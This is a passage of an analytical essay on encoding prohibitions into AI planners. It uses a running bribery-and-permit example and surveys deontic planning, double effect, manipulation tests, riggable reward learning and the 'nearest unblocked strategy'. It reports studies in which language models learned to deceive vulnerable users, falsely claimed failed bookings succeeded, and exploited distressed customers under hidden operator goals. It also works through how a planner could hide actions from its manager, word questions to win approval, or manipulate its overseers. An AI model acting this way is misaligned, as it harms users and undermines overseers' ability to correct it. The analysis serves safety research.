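The simplest way to apply a rule is to generate plans and discard those that break it. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) instead builds a rule against doing harm into the search, so the planner can detect that a plan is impermissible before completing it. *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande) allows conditional obligations on complex actions as well as single steps.

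Temporal logic can express the order of events and, in some versions, how probable they must be. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take rules of the form "with probability at least λ, A holds until B becomes true". A robot might have to avoid a hazard until it reaches its goal with probability at least 0.85. The planner still has an ordinary reward for its task, and it looks for the policy with the highest value among those that obey the rule. Their algorithm works as follows:

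1. Start with a policy that obeys the rule, found by maximising the probability of "A until B".
2. For each state s, compute the value V(s) of the current policy and the probability x(s) that it makes "A until B" true from there. This is 1 where success is certain and 0 where it is impossible. Elsewhere, x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) x(s′), where π(s) is the policy's action in s.
3. For each action a in s, compute y(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′).
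4. Keep the actions for which y(s, a) ≥ λ. If success is impossible from s, keep them all.
5. Among these, find the action with the highest R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), and switch to it if the policy improves.
6. Repeat until a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the algorithm ends with a policy that obeys the rule and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state. The claim that the policy obeys the rule looks too strong. y(s, a) is the chance of success if the planner takes action a once in state s and then returns to the old policy. An action that leaves the robot where it is therefore passes whenever the old policy does, but a robot that always takes this action never reaches its goal. Checking the whole policy again after each change would fix this.

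They tested the algorithm on two small problems, and found the true best policies by listing every possible policy.

| Problem | Rule | Value of the best policy | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Reach state 3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | The best policy |
| Four states | Avoid state 3 until reaching state 2, with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | The best policy |
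| Six states | Reach state 2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | A worse policy |
| Six states | Avoid the hazard until reaching the goal, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | A worse policy |

A variant sometimes picks a kept action at random and adopts it even if it lowers the policy's value, which can help the search escape a poor solution. On the last problem, the best setting made 40% of choices at random and found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. Missing the best policy lowers the planner's reward but doesn't make it break the rule, so a designer who cares mainly about the rule would prefer this kind of failure. Each run took less than a fifth of a second, but the problems had only four or six states, so these times are weak evidence about larger problems.

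*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) puts a theorem prover into the training loop. The prover takes a set of rules and the facts of the current situation, and checks whether an action complies. If the action does not comply, the learner receives a punishment, which it tracks separately from the reward for its task. The rules include strict rules, defeasible rules (which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary), and defeaters (which only block a conclusion).

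The rules also include constitutive norms, which define what counts as what, as well as regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid. "A payment to an inspector beyond the official fee counts as a bribe" is constitutive, and "bribes are forbidden" is regulative. Together they forbid any payment that fits the description, even one nobody anticipated, which a list of deleted actions cannot do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses both types in a complete pipeline for training norm-following learners. In that pipeline, a norm is active when its condition follows from the known facts, and defeated when a permission creates an exception to it.

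### Harm as a means

None of these methods settles what the rules should be. If the designers want a means restriction, the doctrine of double effect is an obvious model. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, list five conditions for an act with both good and bad effects:

- the act itself is good or neutral;
- the agent intends something good;
- the agent intends nothing bad;
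- nothing bad is a means to the goal; and
- the good sufficiently outweighs the bad.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* cites a 2007 study in which many people's answers to moral dilemmas followed the doctrine, whatever their background or ethical views. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) adds the requirement that an act with bad effects be unavoidable. Under this requirement, the firm could not excuse a bribe if it could repair the building.

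To apply the doctrine to whole plans, Lindner and colleagues give every action and fact a number, with negative numbers for bad ones. The goal must include a good fact and no bad ones, and the final state must have a positive total. A fact is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching the goal. By this test, the one death in the trolley case is again a side effect. In the footbridge case, somebody stops the tram by pushing a large man in front of it. Without the man on the track, the five would die, so his death is a means and the plan is impermissible.

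Because of the words "some of", the check has to consider every subset of the places where an effect occurs, which is about a million subsets for 20 places. Suppose that a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if the light is deleted from only one of these actions, so the check must delete it from both to show that light was necessary. If a plan instead presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so the check must delete only one to show that the presses mattered.

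| Principle | What a check of one plan involves | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No bad acts | Looking at each action once | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | Leaving out every subset of the actions | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | Deleting every subset of the occurrences of an effect | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The check on means and four easy ones | co-NP-complete |
| Best outcome | Comparing the result with every reachable state | PSPACE-complete |
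| Neither cause harm nor fail to prevent it | Searching for another plan that avoids each harm | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. Checking a means restriction is therefore harder than checking an action restriction. It is probably easier than determining whether a plan has the best possible outcome, because it involves only variations on one plan.

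### Does the repair pass?

This framework is deterministic, so suppose that each of the firm's three active options is certain to work. All three get the permit through the inspector's favourable opinion, so the opinion is a means in each. If the designers mark any change in that opinion as bad, double effect rules out the repair as well as the bribe.

They could instead give the opinion three values (unfavourable, favourable with good reason, and favourable without good reason) and mark only the last as bad. The repair then passes, while the bribe and the press campaign fail because each gets the permit through an unfounded opinion. This works only if the three values belong to one variable. If "the inspector is misled" is a separate variable, deleting it leaves the opinion favourable and the permit in place, so the deception counts as a side effect. The bribe might still fail as a bad act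 in itself, but the campaign could pass.

Lindner and Bentzen reach a different verdict with their formal version of Kant's rule. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. It is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. If Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will enjoy seeing her happy, he acts impermissibly, although everybody gains. He would act permissibly if Alice's happiness were also one of his goals. Likewise, a passenger has to include the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the journey.

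The repair fails in the same way as the flowers. Forming an opinion affects the inspector and leads to the permit, but the permit is the firm's only goal and does the inspector no good. If the firm added a goal that benefits the inspector, such as a sound decision on the inspector's record, the repair would pass. But the firm could also add the inspector's enrichment to its goals, and the bribe would then treat the inspector as an end. Harm to the future occupants of the faulty building might still rule out the bribe, but on the narrow definition of a means, it does so only if the permit, or something that leads to it, harms them.

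| Action | Double effect, any change of opinion is bad | Double effect, only an unfounded opinion is bad | Kant's rule, the permit is the only goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | fails | passes | fails |
| Bribe the inspector | fails | fails | fails |
| Run a press campaign | fails | fails | fails |

Only the middle column separates honest from dishonest influence, and it does so because the designers have described the difference in the variables. Kant's rule needs a less detailed description of the opinion, but it depends on a list of goals, which is easy to pad. Wołk recounts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's criticism of a version of double effect in which permissibility depends solely on the agent's intention. This criticism applies less to the check on means, which examines how a plan works, than to a rule that depends on which goals the agent has declared.

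### After a rule is broken

A planner may find itself in a situation where somebody has already broken a rule, perhaps by accident. Standard deontic logic copes badly with this, as a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 shows:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: Og.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
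- He does not go: ¬g.

The first two lines imply Ot and the last two imply O¬t, which is a contradiction, even though the story makes sense. Rewriting the third line as O(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but the new line adds nothing because it follows from Og alone, as does the opposite instruction, O(¬g → t).

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions by what they change: the obligation operator, the "if", the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. One solution that changes the operator introduces a conditional obligation, O(q | p), which holds if q is true in the best of the worlds where p is true. The best worlds in which Jones stays at home are ones where he has not promised to come. Under a temporal solution, Jones ought to go and to tell them while he still can, and his duty changes once it is too late.

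The same gap appears in Makarova and Abbas's algorithm, which leaves every action available in a state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied. If the rule were never to pay a bribe, a firm that had paid one would be free to pay more or to hide the first. The designers would have to add a rule for that case, such as an obligation to report the payment and withdraw the application.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) assumes that full compliance may be impossible. Its planner gives each norm a weight and chooses the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. If bribery had a weight of 10 and concealing a bribe had a weight of 4, a firm that had already paid a bribe would face a total of 10 for reporting it and 14 for concealing it, so the firm would report it. The norms can also depend on agents' beliefs, so a duty to report could begin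 when the firm comes to believe that an employee has paid a bribe.

### When rules clash

Suppose the law requires a firm to show the inspector its plans and a contract requires it to keep them secret. In standard deontic logic these obligations contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. Lindner and colleagues describe another kind of conflict, in which a robot forbidden both to cause harm and to fail to prevent it has no permissible plan in either trolley case. Whatever the robot does, someone dies whom another plan would have saved.

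Defeasible logic can resolve such a clash by making one rule an exception to the other, for example by letting a legal duty to disclose override a contract. Another method gives each rule a weight and adds up the violations, but then several minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Both methods require somebody to decide which rule matters more, and a clash that nobody foresaw may have no exception or sensible weight to apply. Makarova and Abbas leave conflicts between norms for later work.

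### Prohibitions under risk

A planner often can't be sure whether an action is of the forbidden kind. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, give the example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether the skier is acting deliberately. If so, shooting may be justified, but if the skier is innocent, an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent forbids it.

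If even the smallest chance of a violation triggers the prohibition, it forbids far too much. A planner could not pay even an official fee, since the inspector might keep the money. Alternatively, the prohibition could apply only when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold. This resembles a cap that must hold with high probability, and it causes a problem when there are two skiers. Suppose that the threshold is 5% and that each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance of killing somebody innocent rises to about 7.8%.

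*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends thresholds by appeal to individualism. The prohibition protects each skier separately, so there is no reason to add up the risks to different people and compare the total with the threshold. This seems reasonable to me as ethics, but I am uneasy about it as a specification for a planner that acts thousands of times. If the planner makes a hundred payments, each 4% likely to be a bribe, the chance of at least one bribe is about 98%.

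Designers could instead apply the threshold to the planner's whole course of action. This would keep the combined risk below 5%, but a planner that kept working would eventually use up its risk allowance and have to stop, however carefully it acted. It would also have a reason to save the allowance for whichever risky action offered the greatest reward.

### Side constraints

A prohibition can seem to defeat its own purpose even when there is no uncertainty. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously. One is to make preventing violations a goal, so that the agent minimises the total number committed by everybody. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, so that the agent maximises its goal, whatever that is, without committing any violations itself.

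Minimising violations and obeying a side constraint lead to different actions when one violation would prevent several. Suppose that three other firms are about to bribe their inspectors, and that this firm could stop them by bribing the head of the inspection office. A planner that minimises the total number of bribes would pay the head of the office, while one with a side constraint against bribery would not. Nozick himself raised the objection that, if violations are so bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one that would prevent three. He answered that people are separate individuals with their own lives, and that using one person for the benefit of others does not respect this. His answer draws on the same Kantian principle that Lindner and Bentzen formalise.

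Side constraints also have a practical advantage for a planner. A planner that minimises everybody's violations may break the rule whenever it estimates that doing so will reduce the total, and it has a reason to watch and control other people. A side constraint gives it no such reason. The weighted planner of 2026 would behave like the minimiser if its total included violations by other agents, or its own later ones. A constraint checked at every step would rule out paying a bribe now even if that would save the firm from paying two next year.

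Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avert a catastrophe. Designers who include such an exception must specify who decides that a catastrophe is coming. If the planner decides, a mistaken prediction is enough to lift the prohibition.

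## People, institutions and the principal as protected variables

A side constraint against manipulating people has to specify which variables it protects, because "the customer" or "the inspector" is not a variable. Designers could protect a person's body, beliefs, preferences, choices or options, and protecting each one leaves the planner different ways to influence the person.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that answers customers' questions for an airline. A customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline's hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

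A rule that protects only the customer's body lets the assistant write anything. A rule that protects the customer's options stops the assistant from withdrawing the refund, but not from lying about it. Protecting beliefs rules out the lie, but perhaps not a threat that the customer is right to believe. Protecting preferences leaves the assistant free to mislead the customer about facts. Protecting the choice itself rules out all advice, because advice is meant to affect choices. These variables are also hard to separate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that an AI system may not clearly separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, and may represent people in terms that humans don't use.

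### Why a ban on all influence fails

Suppose the designers forbid any change in what the customer believes. If the baseline is what the customer would believe had the assistant done nothing, only silence obeys the rule, and the assistant can't confirm the size of the refund. If the baseline is what the customer believed at the start, silence may break the rule too, because a customer who gets no reply concludes that the airline is ignoring the question. Ordinary physical actions also change beliefs, as when a courier leaves a parcel on a doorstep. Some changes are desirable, and a planner should warn its principal of a gas leak.

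Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this would class a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn as manipulative, because the program is useless unless it changes what pupils believe. A cap or a penalty on influence would allow some of it but, as in the permit example, would not favour honest influence.

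### Tests for legitimate influence

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find four features in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One suggested test is to look for an instrumental control incentive using a causal influence diagram. The airline's assistant has one, but so does an honest assistant whose goal is that customers end up with the better option. A model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet, so designers have to examine its training data as well as its goal.

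On their definition, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This excludes accidents, but it may not separate the honest assistant from the dishonest one, since both may plan equally carefully. It may also be unclear whose intent matters. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers the intent of the designer, the product and the user, and suggests that foreseeable effects could replace intent as the test, as in the law of negligence. The airline's intent is explicit in its instructions, but an outsider sees only the conversation. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when an operator's instructions had caused a sales push. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, the detectors could distinguish these pushes from ones the model made by itself only 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.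 Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the 53% to 84%.

Influence is covert to the extent that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The hidden sales goal is clearly covert, but few people know how any recommender system works, so a strict standard would count nearly all of them as covert too. A lenient standard would miss open emotional pressure such as guilt trips. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give this as a reason not to equate manipulation with covertness.

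On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. For example, it harms a customer who would otherwise have taken a $420 refund if it leads them to accept a $150 voucher instead. But this test needs a baseline, and it doesn't cover manipulation that does no obvious harm. Making organ donation the default, for instance, greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to opt out.

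Designers could also rely on consent. The customer consents to advice by asking for it, but not to a sales pitch disguised as advice. The table shows how the tests apply to four replies, the last two of which are invented. The entries are based on the assumptions that the assistant plans its replies to affect the choice, that every pitch for the voucher succeeds, and that the customer would otherwise have taken the refund.

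| Reply | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the refund because money is tight | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Recommends the voucher because money is tight, and hides its goal | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recommends the voucher and admits that the airline prefers it | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Pleads openly that refunds cost staff their jobs | fails | fails | passes | fails | fails |

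Consent gives the most plausible verdicts, but it is hard for a planner to check because it depends on what the customer understood. Marking a permitted causal path wouldn't easily separate the first two replies either, since both influence the choice through the customer's shortage of money. The difference is that being short of money is a good reason to take the larger sum.

A last test is whether the person would endorse the influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. For instance, users could be asked how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. The airline's customer would probably object if they learned of the hidden instructions, but might be content if they never heard of them.

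### Which version of the person judges?

A person's approval after the event is weak evidence that the planner's influence was acceptable if that influence also produced the approval. Asking beforehand is difficult too, because the person's later wishes may conflict with their earlier ones. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

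They represent everything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including beliefs, moods and preferences, by a variable θ, which the planner's actions can change. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The designers must then choose which value of θ to use in scoring each step:

- the current one, giving Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ);
- the final one, giving Σₜ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ), where H is the end of the run; or
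- the initial one, giving Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ).

The example of Bob, a user who likes conspiracy posts only once he believes in the conspiracies, shows the problem with the first two ways of scoring. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the first post scores -100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him produces a net gain from the third step. If we score every step by his final preferences, converting him produces a net gain immediately.

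The initial Bob is a better judge if he doesn't believe in conspiracies, but relying on initial preferences can also lead to a bad result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although Derek, once he is a poet, rates every further step at −10. The assistant would do the same if it used the preferences Derek would have had without it, because he would have kept his ambition.

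A more cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the planner could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Changing the planning horizon isn't a general solution either. A planner that looks one step ahead may use clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A planner that looks further ahead can account for that loss of trust, but it also has time to influence the user in slower ways.

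Carroll, Foote and colleagues add that people can judge the same numbers differently when the story changes. If the posts taught Bob to enjoy opera rather than to believe in conspiracies, many people would welcome the influence. The formulas are the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable.

### Training on users' approval

Training a language model on users' ratings resembles letting the final self judge, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down after one or two exchanges. Each round of training made the model more likely to give replies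 like the best-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the worst-rated ones. The updated model then talked to more users, and this repeated until ratings stopped rising.

In four settings, simulated users talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist, tried to book travel through a tool that failed, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked political questions. At first, harmful replies could win over all the users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and agreeing with extreme political views.

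In the therapy setting, the researchers then limited this weakness to a minority of users, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave the other users appropriate advice. That information hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

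The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- Adding ordinary safety-training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests.
- Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as bad examples, but none was best everywhere. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

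Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training on users' ratings. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a model can learn to target a small group without anyone intending it to.

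### Later evidence from real users and newer models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination with other changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said OpenAI would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

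*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real users also reward some harmful influence. In Claude.ai feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred such conversations too.

Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models a sales goal through their instructions instead of training them on ratings. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they recorded which of two options a model recommended without the goal, then told it to promote the other. They compared vulnerable customers with customers who reported the opposite, such as having no money worries. Fourteen models promoted the assigned option, and twelve exploited distress or money trouble to do so. Across the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate of exploitation 10.4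 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the comparison group. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the option in at most 2.1% of replies, while the newest Gemini model had differences of 21.6 points for money trouble and 19.4 for distress. The customers were invented, so these figures measure only what models attempt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied both attempts and success with 10,101 participants, and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. A limit on manipulative replies and a limit on changes in people's beliefs therefore need separate tests.

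### Institutions

A price, a court's verdict and an election result all depend on the acts of many people. Designers can protect the outcome, the people whose acts produce it, or the procedure that turns those acts into the outcome.

Protecting a price from every change would stop a planner from trading, since each purchase may move the price a little. Financial regulators generally define market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of real supply and demand, according to Carroll, Chan and colleagues. That definition protects how prices form but lets honest trades change them. US law also requires intent, unlike UK law.

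Suppose the city refuses the firm its permit and the firm appeals to five judges, who decide by majority. Each judge would independently support the firm with probability 0.2, so the firm wins with probability 0.06 if it does nothing else. A bribe raises one judge's probability to 0.95, and sound new evidence raises every judge's to 0.7. The two caps in the table limit the change in a probability to 0.35.

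| What the firm does | Chance of winning | Cap on the verdict | Cap on each judge's opinion | Procedure protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes one judge | 0.17 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Has the rules changed so that one vote is enough | 0.67 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Presents sound new evidence | 0.84 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

Protecting the procedure is the only option that allows the honest action and forbids the other two. The designers would have to specify who may sit on the panel, what the judges may consider, how they count votes and who may change these rules. This is easier for a court than for an election, where most influence on voters happens outside the formal procedure. A campaign can tailor messages to discourage particular groups from voting, so to protect an election, the designers must also decide what counts as legitimate influence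 on each voter.

### Instructions and questions

A principal's instructions must affect what the planner does, but the planner should not choose those instructions. Holtman's design removes the planner's direct reason to seize the terminal that delivers them. A planner that doesn't know what its principal wants still has to ask, and it can affect the answer by choosing whom, when and how to ask.

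Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker would earn the child a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, but only the career that the parent names counts. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Such a learning process is riggable. It is unriggable if the planner's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it expects to learn. In symbols,

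Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every π,

where h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the planner might learn from it, weighted by their probabilities.

A planner can exploit even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin decides whether a program plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to making the other side win. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable, but the program makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning. A stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment, which the planner can discover but not change. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are certain to agree.

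Armstrong and colleagues tested a riggable learner in a small grid world where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Even when its information already established that the mother would say "banker", it went to ask her, because only a spoken answer counted. This earned it 9.5 instead of the 9.9 available by going straight to the money. When both parents would have said "doctor", it asked neither. It assigned equal probability to each career being right and went to the money, for an expected reward of 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, while an uninfluenceable learner earned 0.9.

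The wording of a question can matter as much as who receives it. In the permit example, suppose the planner may bribe the inspector only if its manager agrees, and otherwise runs the press campaign. The manager would say yes to "Shall I handle the inspector in the usual way?" with probability 0.6, and to "Shall I bribe the inspector?" with probability 0.05. The planner's expected value is 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.9 with the vague question and about 7.1 with the clear one, so it asks the vague one.

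A counterfactual reward is based on the instructions the principal would have written if nobody had switched the planner on, so the planner has no reason to steer the principal's answers. However, that hypothetical principal could not have learned from the planner's reports or mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making it uninfluenceable means deciding a great deal before it starts.

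### Whoever can stop the planner

The principal also matters to the planner as somebody who may stop it. In Clark's analysis, if X is what a planner expects to achieve without interference, v is the probability that somebody intervenes, and L is the average loss when they do, then

expected achievement = X − vL

Reducing v is therefore worth up to vL, whatever the goal. Suppose the firm's manager cancels one in five bribed applications after the bribe is paid. The bribe is then worth 0.8 × 9.5 − 1 = 6.6, so the planner prefers the campaign, which is worth 7. But if the planner can hide the bribe from the manager for less than 1.5, it will pay the bribe and hide it.

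Clark distinguishes people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so. A planner can leave the off-switch working but persuade everyone that they will never need it, and protecting only the switch would not prevent this. Forbidding the planner any effect on people's propensity to use the switch would go too far, because good work also gives them less reason to use it.

A planner with the goal of promoting human welfare might still manipulate the few people who can stop it, even though that goal rules out exterminating humanity. If ten people oversee a system that serves a million, and everybody's welfare counts equally, ruining the welfare of all ten reduces total welfare by only 0.001%. The argument fails if the goal treats people's autonomy as a side constraint, or if manipulating the overseers harms everyone they protect. It also fails if the planner expects its overseers to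 correct its mistakes, because L may then be negative. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common it is for planners to lack that expectation.

### Planners that know little about people

A planner with a poor model of people would find it harder to manipulate them on purpose. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, call for more work on safe systems that don't model people. They imagine a system that designs a city's public transport. If it has learned what people approve of, the approval of human auditors is weaker evidence that its design is good, because it may have chosen the design to win approval. They also worry that a small bug could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them.

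They acknowledge several difficulties. It is hard to tell a system what people want if it has no model of people, and modelling them may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Even an abstract task can reveal something about whoever set it. A system trained on human text is much more likely to develop a model of people than one trained in an artificial world, so language models are poor candidates for this approach.

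A planner that doesn't model people also can't make the predictions needed to protect a person's opinion with caps, penalties or means restrictions, though it could still obey a list of forbidden actions. In the permit example, it could work out the cheapest sound repair, but someone at the firm would have to deal with the inspector.

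## Reaching a forbidden result by a permitted route

A list of forbidden actions protects an inspector's opinion only if the planner has no other way to change it. In the permit example, when the bribe is forbidden, the planner runs the press campaign instead, because the campaign, like the bribe, makes a favourable opinion likely and costs less than a repair.

When designers bar a planner from one strategy, it moves to the best one that remains, which is often a variant that only just escapes the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system meant to make people happy decides to give them heroin. If its designers forbid heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Similarly, when a law bans a profitable practice, people often switch to a close variant that the wording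 doesn't cover.

Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, did something similar in the early 1980s when designing fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange down, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't make the whole fleet less agile.

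### When to expect a substitute

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The planner chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some other way, so that whatever favoured X also favours strategies like it.
- The domain is rich, with too many strategies close to X for the designers to be sure they have described them all.
- The planner's goal leaves out some of what the designers value. Otherwise a bad X′ would score badly without any ban.

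Reaching a forbidden result by a permitted route is a problem only when the planner searches for alternatives, has too many options for a designer to check, and pursues a goal that isn't exactly defined. A program that follows a fixed script doesn't look for an alternative when somebody deletes a line. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who forbids the centre can check that no other square does the same job. Chess is too large to check in this way, but its rules define winning exactly, so it is acceptable for a chess program that is denied one winning move to find another.

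The permit example fails the second precondition. It has only four actions, so the designers can delete both the bribe and the campaign, and the planner will then repair the building. A real firm could also hire the inspector's former boss, sponsor the inspector's football club or commission a flattering survey.

### Listing what is allowed, or learning what the bans are for

One answer is to list the permitted actions instead of the forbidden ones. If the firm's planner may only repair the building or do nothing, it chooses the repair, and nobody has to think to forbid press campaigns beforehand. But the planner then can't use a good action that nobody listed.

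The description of each permitted action also has to be precise. If "repair" covers plastering over a crack, the planner may do that instead of fixing the crack. Even well-described actions can combine into a forbidden plan, as when two harmless payments together amount to a forbidden one. Ten actions can form 100,000 sequences of five steps, and a designer who has approved each action has not examined any of those sequences.

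Armstrong suggested having the planner learn what a set of bans is for. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and once that is forbidden too, a red one. After enough of these bans, a robot that looks for the general rule should stop breaking vases. Armstrong hoped that varied bans might even lead a planner to infer prohibitions unlike any of the examples, but he left this as an open question. He also worried that the planner might learn to manipulate people instead.

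A commenter objected that the problem was artificial, because a child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. Another thought that neural networks might avoid the loophole because "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases, but the intended rule isn't always the simplest. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the hypothesis that reward comes from the button is simple and fits all the data, and it leads the system to seize the button.

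The permit example has the same difficulty. Suppose the designers forbid paying the inspector, giving presents to the inspector's husband and hiring the inspector's son. These bans fit the rule "influence the opinion only through the building", but they also fit "give nothing of value to the inspector's family", which allows the press campaign. The designers could rule out the second interpretation by also banning press campaigns, but only if they thought of press campaigns in advance.

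*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a test of training a reward model on known exploits. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's replies during training. The researchers turned exploits of one reward model into about 15,000 training examples, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. The language model exploited the new one too. Its score kept rising, while its quality on a separate test rose at first and then fell. Most of the exploits differed from those found with the original reward model.

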